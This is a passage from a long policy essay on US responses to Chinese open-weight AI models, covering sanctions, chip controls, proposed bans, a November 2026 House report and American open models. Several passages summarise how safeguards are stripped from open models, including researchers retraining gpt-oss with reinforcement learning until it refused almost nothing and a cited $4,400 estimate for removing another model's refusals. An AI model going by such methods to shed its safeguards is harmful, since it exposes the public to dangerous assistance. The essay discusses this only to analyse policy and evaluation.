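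Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Uren reported. Sanctions can go further than the Entity List by forbidding Americans to do any business with a company. In some cases, they could also affect published weights. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions prohibited such agreements, large American cloud companies could not legally offer the model, while smaller companies could still use it under the standard licence.

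Republican Representative Bill Huizenga proposed linking penalties to distillation. Under his draft bill, described in Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), the government would identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract answers from American models, then consider adding them to the Entity List or sanctioning them. This is closer to a rule about conduct, since a company could avoid the penalty by not copying, but the draft does not cover American companies that do the same to their competitors.

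### Chips and cloud services

Limits on chips can slow the development of future Chinese models but can't affect weights already public. American officials have focused on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. The White House's Michael Kratsios, for example, accused Moonshot of using computing clusters in Thailand. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

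Congress may add further limits through the defence act for fiscal year 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write in *The NDAA* that the annual act attracts AI proposals because it is one of the few bills Congress passes every year. In July, they found provisions in the drafts on AI procurement and on the AI capabilities of America's adversaries. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The chip provisions remained in dispute, and Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that they would harm the American chip industry. On December 3, Congress was still deciding whether to include stricter chip export controls, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*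 (2026).

The government could also restrict cloud services inside the United States. The Commerce Department can block foreign information technology that threatens national security, and the Just Security essay suggests using this power to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. As a precedent, the department banned Kaspersky's products in June 2024 because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence services. In January 2025, it also restricted a whole category of products, technology for internet-connected cars from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

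Officials had already circulated draft rules of this kind for Chinese open models, without result. A hosting ban would have an effect because many customers don't own the hardware to run a large model themselves. It also fits the argument in Khawam's Lawfare article that once weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Companies could still run copies on their own servers unless the rule also prohibited use.

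### A general prohibition

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the most sweeping proposal on January 29, 2025, during the first alarm about DeepSeek. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, exports of American AI technology to China, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research between the two countries. Downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as an import, and the bill makes no exception for models that pass safety tests. Violations would carry the penalties in export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison.

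OpenAI's proposal to the White House in March 2025 was narrower and less clear. The company called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and recommended banning Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. A spokesperson then told TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to stop people from using DeepSeek, but wanted foreign data centres to avoid risky Chinese technology in return for access to American chips. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so it would have gained customers from a ban. The proposal refers to harmful conduct but applies only to Chinese products.

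#### Free speech

A general ban would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether this protection extends to model weights is uncertain. Nobody can read weights as they would read a program, but researchers publish and study them, and people use them to produce text.

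The outcome of a court challenge would depend heavily on the government's reason for the ban. A ban meant to protect Americans from Chinese propaganda would restrict what they can read, which courts rarely allow. The data concerns behind the TikTok law don't apply to weights that people run themselves. Preventing cyberattacks would be a better reason, but a ban on all Chinese models would cover thousands of small ones that are of little use to hackers and leave capable American open-weight models available.

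The president would struggle to impose such a ban without Congress. The 1977 law that gives him emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials", an exemption that helped TikTok defeat his orders in court in 2020. Developers could argue that it also covers published weights.

#### Enforcement

Officials could easily remove DeepSeek's app from American app stores, but finding every copy of its weights would be much harder. People can store the files on offline computers, and companies may have no invoice for a model they downloaded for free. Officials would therefore have to rely on voluntary disclosure, informants or searches of private computers.

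A ban would still change how large companies behave, since few would risk prosecution to save money on customer service. It would deter criminals much less, since they already break the law, and it would not affect those abroad. A ban would therefore do more to reduce American dependence on Chinese AI than to prevent the misuse of powerful open models, though supporters often cite both dangers.

### The House report of November 20, 2026

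Moolenaar's China committee and the Homeland Security Committee, led by Andrew Garbarino, first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026 and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The staff also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, businesses and researchers.

When the investigation began, Moolenaar said Airbnb and Anysphere had built products on "Chinese Communist AI models", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The phrase condemns the models for their origin without describing how they work. After the letter to DoorDash, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically motivated and warned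 that it would raise costs for Americans. Although Global Times is state-run, the warning about costs is plausible because the committees themselves found that American companies chose these models partly for their low price.

#### What the companies were doing

Airbnb ran adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers. One powered an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

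Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. This is the report's best example of why disclosure matters, because Cursor's customers could not weigh a risk they didn't know about.

#### The five findings

The committees' first finding was that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to trace. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository. The committees also found that companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance, and that the United States has no competitive alternative. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor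 Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

In its third finding, the report repeated the accusation that Chinese developers had copied American models, and added that American companies also help them openly. It cited a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling businesses earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. These sales weaken the claim that Chinese progress depends on theft.

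The fourth finding was that Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on China, and that developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away. The committees quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap technology exports that tie foreign users to China. They noted that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. But downloaded weights keep working whatever Beijing decides, so a company would lose access to future versions but keep the model it already has. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that the company could stop most other uses almost immediately.

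The fifth finding was that the risks are growing. The committees cited an estimate that someone could reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400. They also cited research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when prompts mention politically sensitive subjects. In CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, such prompts made severe security flaws up to 50% more likely, according to the Just Security essay. This is a good reason to test Chinese coding models in unusual ways, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the flaws, because censorship training could unintentionally affect other answers.

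The committees also found Chinese military projects that required DeepSeek and other Chinese models, including one project for a network with no internet connection. These projects show that the models are useful to the Chinese military. They are weaker evidence that the developers cooperate with the military, because anyone can download the published weights.

#### The recommendations

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the report's 12 recommendations fall into five groups. The first is about building an American alternative. The second is about "knowing what is running", and involves a standard for recording a model's origins and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. The third covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The fourth would penalise illicit distillation, and the fifth calls for lasting rules and cooperation with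 allies.

The strictest recommendations would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Agencies could get waivers only in limited cases. The committees did not ask Congress to ban ordinary companies such as Airbnb from using the models, so their recommendations are milder than Hawley's bill, despite the report's alarmed language.

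Most of the recommendations about Chinese models depend on the developer's nationality. A bill of materials could cover every developer equally, but the contract ban would exclude a Chinese model even if it were better tested than a permitted American one. Part of the justification may be in the report's classified annex, but neither the public nor the companies can check whether the evidence there is better than in the public report.

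### Testing, restriction and prohibition

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should treat Chinese models like any others, requiring safety tests and barring models that fail them from the market. This approach would judge developers by their conduct, so one in Hangzhou would face the same requirements as one in San Francisco and could meet them in the same way.

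MacCarthy's plan would need a new law, because the federal government's existing review of new models is voluntary. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that the review also apparently leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American. A mandatory test could stop American cloud companies from hosting a model that failed, but a Chinese company could still publish the weights abroad, and anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them.

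The content of the test would also matter. If a model had to keep its safeguards after users retrained it, probably no current open-weight model would pass, and the rule would effectively ban open-weight models. If testers examined only the original version, they would miss how easily people can remove its refusals. One compromise would be to require that a model stay below a certain level of danger even without safeguards. This would exclude the models most capable of hacking but could allow weaker open models from any country.

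The Just Security essay also proposes starting with tests, in the form of regular public evaluations costing about $60 million a year, followed by standards covering jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden flaws and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. NIST can issue such standards but can't make them binding, so they would take effect only if companies and federal buyers adopted them, as they did with earlier NIST guidance on protecting sensitive information. The Commerce Department would then use the test results to decide which Chinese models, developers and uses to restrict.

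This plan bases restrictions on both conduct and nationality. Any model that met the standards would count as safe, but the trade powers behind the restrictions apply only to foreign technology. A Chinese company would also find it very hard to pass the test for ideological alignment without breaking Chinese law, at least with the version of its model it offers in China. Even a company that passed would face the chip controls and sanctions in the essay's separate campaign to weaken China's AI developers. The plan's advantage over MacCarthy's is that the government could begin under existing law.

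Supporters of prohibition can reply that tests will never find every hidden flaw, and that Beijing could order a company to add one after its earlier models had passed. Raleigh (2026), in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, makes a related argument about dependence, censorship and Chinese political leverage. If these are the main dangers, good test results only partly address them. But the argument applies to every Chinese company, including one that has done nothing wrong, and it is much stronger for a model used in a power station than for one that summarises customer complaints.

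The three positions differ most clearly when a model's test results don't match what people expect from its nationality.

| Position | Chinese model that passes | American open-weight model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same mandatory tests for all | Allowed | Kept off the market |
| Tests followed by trade restrictions | Counts as safe, though its developer may still face chip controls | Counts as unsafe, but the trade restrictions don't apply |
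| General prohibition | Banned | Allowed |

Several opponents of a ban still want some restrictions. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published an essay in July 2026 warning that bans "may appear decisive" but often replace the harder work of enforcing existing laws and setting security standards. Uren opposed an outright ban because Chinese open-weight models are cheap, good at security work and able to run on a company's own hardware. He also doubted that Beijing would let its companies keep publishing increasingly powerful hacking tools. If China restricted such releases, American companies would lose access to new models without action by Congress, but the weights already in circulation would remain available.

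## American open-weight models as a national asset

The House committees called for an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, repeating what had been White House policy since July 2025. In 2023, members of Congress had worried about open weights from an American company, Meta.

### Criticism of Llama

Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked the weights about a week later. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They warned that people could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed those risks. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download. That September, protesters outside its San Francisco office objected that nobody could take back the weights once they were released.

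Critics later made the same complaints about DeepSeek. Hawley also wrote the January 2025 bill to ban imports of Chinese AI, so at least one prominent opponent of Chinese models had objected to American open weights first.

A Commerce Department agency disagreed with the senators. In July 2024, it advised the government to monitor powerful open models but not restrict them yet, because there was too little evidence of harm. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Critics could now argue that open release helped China.

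### The Action Plan and the ATOM Project

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, reversed this argument. It called for "leading open models founded on American values" and attributed "geostrategic value" to open weights because they could become global standards in business and research. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

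The administration's plan left each developer to choose between open and closed release. It listed five measures to support open models. Four concerned computing power and research, and one concerned helping smaller businesses adopt the models. None of the five involved safety testing, which the plan covered elsewhere.

On August 4, Nathan Lambert launched the American Truly Open Models (ATOM) Project. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published on Interconnects, he wrote that at least five Chinese laboratories were releasing models as good as or better than the best American one, while the United States depended on Meta. He wanted the country to maintain at least one open-model laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips. His main concern was research, because American scientists were doing much of their reinforcement learning work with Alibaba's Qwen. He also mentioned fears of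 hidden flaws and censorship, and compared cheap Chinese models to exports sold below cost. Lambert worked at Ai2, which trains open models and could have gained from funding for such a laboratory, though he wrote that he was not raising money.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss the next day, in two sizes and under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

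The developers of earlier open models, including Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, had reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that this was not enough, because a determined attacker would change the model first. They therefore changed the model themselves. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a similar model from scratch.

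The researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. The model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible at biology and another at hacking.

On one test about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outscored human experts. Testing only for refusals would have missed this ability. But the retrained version was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also trailed OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level. The version retrained for hacking barely improved on the original, and neither completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

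Wallace and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking on biology. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but its lead was small on most tests. In tests by SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the retraining. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to release the model.

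The study probably overstates the difference between gpt-oss and the Chinese models, because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the Chinese models. It may understate what a skilled attacker could achieve, because the researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. OpenAI also judged its own product by its own thresholds, although it consulted outside experts and disclosed which of their recommendations it had not adopted.

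OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss also depended on its Chinese competitors. The model added little risk partly because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already released models of similar ability. Five months before the release, OpenAI had recommended banning some Chinese models. A Chinese developer could now use gpt-oss to justify its next release in the same way. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if each one added little.

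### American releases in 2026

Several American companies published open models over the following year, including Nvidia's Nemotron. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, unveiled Inkling in July 2026 (Nusca, 2026, *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*). Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, and Reflection AI published the weights of Beam the next day.

Users adopted some of these models quickly. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. The larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short.

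The newest American models still trail the best Chinese ones. Reflection trained Beam for four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's most advanced chips (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*), about the number Lambert had asked for. Reflection says Beam performed about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. Neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons.

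### What supporters hope to gain

Of the claims supporters make, the one with the best evidence is that open models bring influence. Developers adapt published models and share the results, so a popular model affects what many other people build. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the basis for 1% of new adapted models on Hugging Face in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Over a similar period, Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Developers evidently can take up an open model quickly, but they also switch quickly. This weakens both the fear that Chinese models will tie users to China permanently and the hope that American models would secure lasting influence.

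Supporters also want a supply chain that American buyers can trust. In 2025, startups were building mostly on Qwen while larger companies hesitated to use Chinese models, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* that Reflection is offering Beam to Western companies and governments that cannot or do not want to use Chinese models. In May 2026, Reflection agreed to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War.

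Buyers' trust in these models rests largely on American law and the companies' reputations. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Reflection has gone further than many developers by publishing the recipes for Beam's later stages of training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*).

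American models would also give users an alternative if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing new ones. But American companies can also stop publishing models, or attach conditions to their use. Under Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, a company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 contains a very similar condition.

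Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described American open models as a possible opportunity for Britain and other middle powers. Countries that used these models would still depend on the United States for new ones, but they would be safer from sudden withdrawal. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5, which it could not have done if they had already downloaded the weights.

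### Proposals for safer open models

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that banning open-weight models would leave their development to China, and that Washington should make safer open-weight models a national priority. The United States has strong safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. Hedlin thinks the country could find ways to remove dangerous abilities and build safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. It could then share these methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

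Hedlin's second argument is that strong American open models would help the United States negotiate with China. If the US government proposed limits on powerful open models when no American model was strong enough to be affected, the Chinese government could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to harm Chinese companies. With strong American open models, both countries would have something to give up. This is a good answer to the suspicion that American standards bind only foreigners.

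The safety argument is weaker because it depends on methods that developers have not perfected. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology material, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well at biology as expected from its general ability. They wrote that safe releases would probably require new techniques, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

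Chinese models would remain available even if American developers released a safer one. Criminals can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protection, so the American model would do little to stop them unless Chinese developers adopted the same methods. The American model would do more for ordinary users if it also resisted agent hijacking.

Hedlin proposes three forms of support:

- The government would promise in advance to pay American developers whose open models met set criteria for performance and safety. The total would be tens of billions of dollars.
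- Some federal agencies would prefer secure American open models to closed ones.
- The leading closed laboratories would sell American open-model developers the right to distil their models.

Hedlin justifies the payments partly on the grounds that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money. Yet investors had valued Reflection at $25 billion by April 2026, six months before it published its first model. A stronger reason for the payments is that the government could make them conditional on safety tests.

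The third proposal undermines part of the case against Chinese companies. American officials have said that distillation strips out safeguards, but Hedlin recommends distillation as part of a plan for safer models. The technique is the same, except that the American developers would have permission and pay for it. This suggests that the well-founded objection to Chinese distillation is about consent and competition.

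The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 policy brief, proposes giving AI laboratories protection from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the leading laboratories want protection from it so that they can work together against threats such as Chinese distillation. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before publication. The protection would cover cooperation but not harm that a published model later caused.

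A release schedule would help developers who cannot plan around what the brief calls "voluntary and one-off" American releases. It could also pressure evaluators, much as Z.ai's announced publication date weakened its review of GLM-5.3. Requiring a model to pass evaluation before release would prevent this only if evaluators could delay the release indefinitely. They would also need to test retrained versions of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

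### What an American origin changes

| Concern | Does an American origin help? |
|---|---|
| Removable safeguards | No, because anyone can retrain the weights |
| Hidden behaviour | Somewhat, because American authorities can investigate the developer, but a hidden flaw is just as hard to find |
| Censorship | It avoids Chinese censorship rules, but not every political bias |
| Legal compulsion | It helps American users, while foreigners may worry about Washington's powers |
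| Testing before release | Only if the developer actually does the tests |

The first row covers the danger critics of open weights mention most often. A criminal who retrains Beam poses the same problem as one who retrains Kimi K3, if the models are equally capable. American developers also don't always train their models to refuse more often than Chinese developers do, as Nemotron 3 Ultra's biology results showed.

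Supporters of American open models have a reasonable case about hidden behaviour, censorship and legal compulsion, which are questions of security and loyalty. They apply a double standard when they call Chinese weights reckless because nobody can recall them after release, but praise American weights without mentioning that they cannot be recalled either. The Action Plan's section on open models comes close to doing this.

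American policymakers also describe the two countries' aims unevenly. The administration hopes that American open models will become global standards, while the House committees treat the spread of Chinese ones as a plan to make other countries dependent. Americans can reasonably prefer their own country's influence to China's, but that preference doesn't affect whether a release is safe.

The critics are easier to defend when they treat gpt-oss differently from some Chinese models. OpenAI published evidence about what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss, whereas DeepSeek published no safety tests alongside V3.2. Even the tests DeepSeek has since promised are less demanding than trying to retrain a model to cause harm.

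### Whether newer American models met the gpt-oss standard

Meta's public case for Muse Spark Open is less complete than OpenAI's was for gpt-oss. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training, found strong safeguards and met its own thresholds for release. It did not mention trying to retrain the model for harmful purposes. It referred readers to a separate model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report, which would come after the weights were public.

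Such a test would be especially relevant to this model. Meta released it with software for further training, including reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Reinforcement learning was the main method Wallace and colleagues used to remove gpt-oss's refusals. People can also run Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers, where no company can monitor how they use it.

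Reflection's refusal rates for Beam and its small trial with novices don't meet the gpt-oss standard either, because neither shows what a well-funded attacker could do with a retrained version of the model.

OpenAI's reassuring results for gpt-oss don't apply to these models. Muse Spark Open has about seven times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss and came out 14 months later, after open models had become much better at hacking. Meta could settle much of the question in its full report by showing how capable the model becomes when someone deliberately trains it to do harm.

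## Whether the accusation protects established companies

Meta and Reflection now sell themselves as American replacements for Chinese developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have the most business to lose to cheap Chinese models. Critics say this explains much of the alarm. Their claim has four parts:

1. Established companies gain if customers distrust cheaper competitors.
2. They promote that distrust.
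3. The government acts on it.
4. The danger is smaller than they claim.

The critics have to show both that OpenAI and Anthropic profit from warning about Chinese models and that the companies exaggerate the danger. If the models were as dangerous as the companies suggest, the public would need the warnings even though the companies profited from them.

### Capture, protectionism and Yandle's bootleggers

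Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Protectionism means using government power to shield domestic producers from foreign competition. Critics of the AI companies often call both "capture", but the two would hurt different people. If Washington required tests that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could afford, that would be capture, and it would hurt American startups as well as foreign companies. A ban on Chinese models would be protectionism, because it would not restrain any American developer and would help Meta as much as OpenAI.

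In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how companies that stand to profit from a rule and sincere campaigners can end up supporting the same one. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, the bootleggers had profits to spend on persuading the politicians, and neither group had to lie or talk to the other.

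Yandle's theory also suggests looking at the details of a rule, because the two groups want different ones. Someone who worried only about misuse of AI would want the same limits on equally capable American open-weight models, while someone who worried about sales would be content with limits on Chinese ones. One company can contain both kinds of people, and one person can have both motives. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, wrote that it is easy to believe in a company's special concern for safety when its success will make many employees rich.

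### What the companies stand to gain

Cheaper Chinese models give OpenAI and Anthropic a clear reason to want less competition. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) at roughly 40% lower cost. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) credited Chinese models in general with about 90% of an American model's capabilities at lower prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to want less competition.

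The established companies did not need protection to survive. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) that the leading laboratories "will be fine". But a fast-growing company can still want protection to keep its prices high.

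Google, the other main established company, has more mixed interests. As The Decoder pointed out, it sells access to open models through its cloud service and publishes its own Gemma models. Google could therefore lose customers as well as competitors if open models were restricted.

### How far they promote the distrust

OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI proposed banning some Chinese models. In July 2026, one of its executives warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that both companies had pushed for restrictions on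 Chinese rivals. In Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), a source close to the administration said that every three to five months, leading laboratories "or their allies" brought officials an idea for banning open-source models.

Much of the evidence about private lobbying comes from unnamed people, and "allies" might include people neither company asked to lobby. Lobbying records would not settle the matter, because American companies have to disclose how much they spend and which issues they raise, but not what they ask for.

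OpenAI's public position is more favourable to open models. On July 24, 2026, it joined more than 200 other organisations, including Google, in signing Microsoft's open letter. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". However, it does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still want restrictions on Chinese models.

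Cisco and CrowdStrike also signed, although Cisco's test had drawn wide attention to DeepSeek's weak safeguards and CrowdStrike had reported security flaws in DeepSeek's code. Both companies sell security products, so they profit when customers use risky models and worry about them, and they have less to gain from a ban. Their signatures are evidence that some companies that warn about Chinese models do not want open models restricted.

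Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years.

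Lambert had argued two weeks earlier that Anthropic was in effect asking for a ban anyway. He said that punishing the Chinese developers for distillation would destroy the American businesses that rely on them, because products built on open models need a steady supply of better ones. This overstates the harm, since a Chinese developer that did not copy could still supply those businesses. But Lambert also complained that Anthropic had shared "minimal technical evidence", and without evidence an innocent company would struggle to clear its name. His argument that a company with such powerful technology should be able to secure its own service is weaker, since a powerful model doesn't help much in telling a distiller from a customer if each account's requests look ordinary.

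### The exchange between Dean Ball and Will Manidis

In July 2026, Dean Ball published a widely shared response to Kimi K3. Ball is a former White House adviser on AI policy and now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. He described how the government might discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning the models. Agencies would issue warnings, and businesses would come to see the models as a "regulatory risk".

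Such warnings can work because large companies are cautious. If a bank used a Chinese model after the National Security Agency had warned against it, and hackers then stole its customers' data, the bank would struggle to defend its choice. To avoid that risk, its lawyers may tell it to switch suppliers even though no rule requires it to. An informal warning would also be harder to challenge in court than a ban. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) called Ball's scenario "protectionism without the usual burden of proving underpricing" or injury to American companies.

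Will Manidis, who co-founded the healthcare AI company ScienceIO, called Ball's comments regulatory capture. He had an obvious reason to be suspicious, because Ball worked for OpenAI and was describing a policy that would help it. Ball replied that he was predicting the policy, not recommending it.

There is good evidence that the prediction was realistic. In 2025, officials had considered a National Security Agency warning about Chinese AI laboratories. In July 2026, a source familiar with government discussions told Axios that officials were relying on purchasing rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

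But a prediction like this can help cause what it predicts. If a senior OpenAI employee with White House experience forecasts legal trouble for Chinese models, cautious buyers may drop them before any agency acts. If OpenAI was also privately asking officials for such warnings, Manidis's accusation would be largely right, though "protectionism" would be the more accurate word. The reports of lobbying make that plausible, but they don't connect the lobbying to Ball's post.

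Truth on the Market also addressed the complaint that Chinese companies are dumping, or selling below cost to weaken competitors. A company that does this usually has to raise its prices later to recover its losses, and the article questioned whether a developer could do so after giving its weights away. The argument is convincing for models that people already have but less so for future ones, because the House committees found that Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.

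### Whether the government acts on the warnings

If OpenAI and Anthropic controlled policy, Washington would probably have restricted Chinese models by now. The administration dropped several proposals to do so in 2025. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's account of a New York Times report, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

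The White House began to defend open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The White House says its voluntary framework for reviewing new models does not restrict open models once companies have released them (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The government has also restricted the companies making the accusation. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A government trying to protect Anthropic would be very unlikely to take the company's best products off the market. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. Five Democratic senators warned that inconsistent rules for American models would push customers towards foreign vendors, including Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026).

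Anthropic has had more success with the measures it requests openly. The State Department later named the three companies Anthropic had accused of distillation, and November's rule on foreign data centres addressed the kind of workaround Amodei had complained about in July. Anthropic may have influenced both decisions, but the US government had been tightening chip controls since 2022 for its own reasons.

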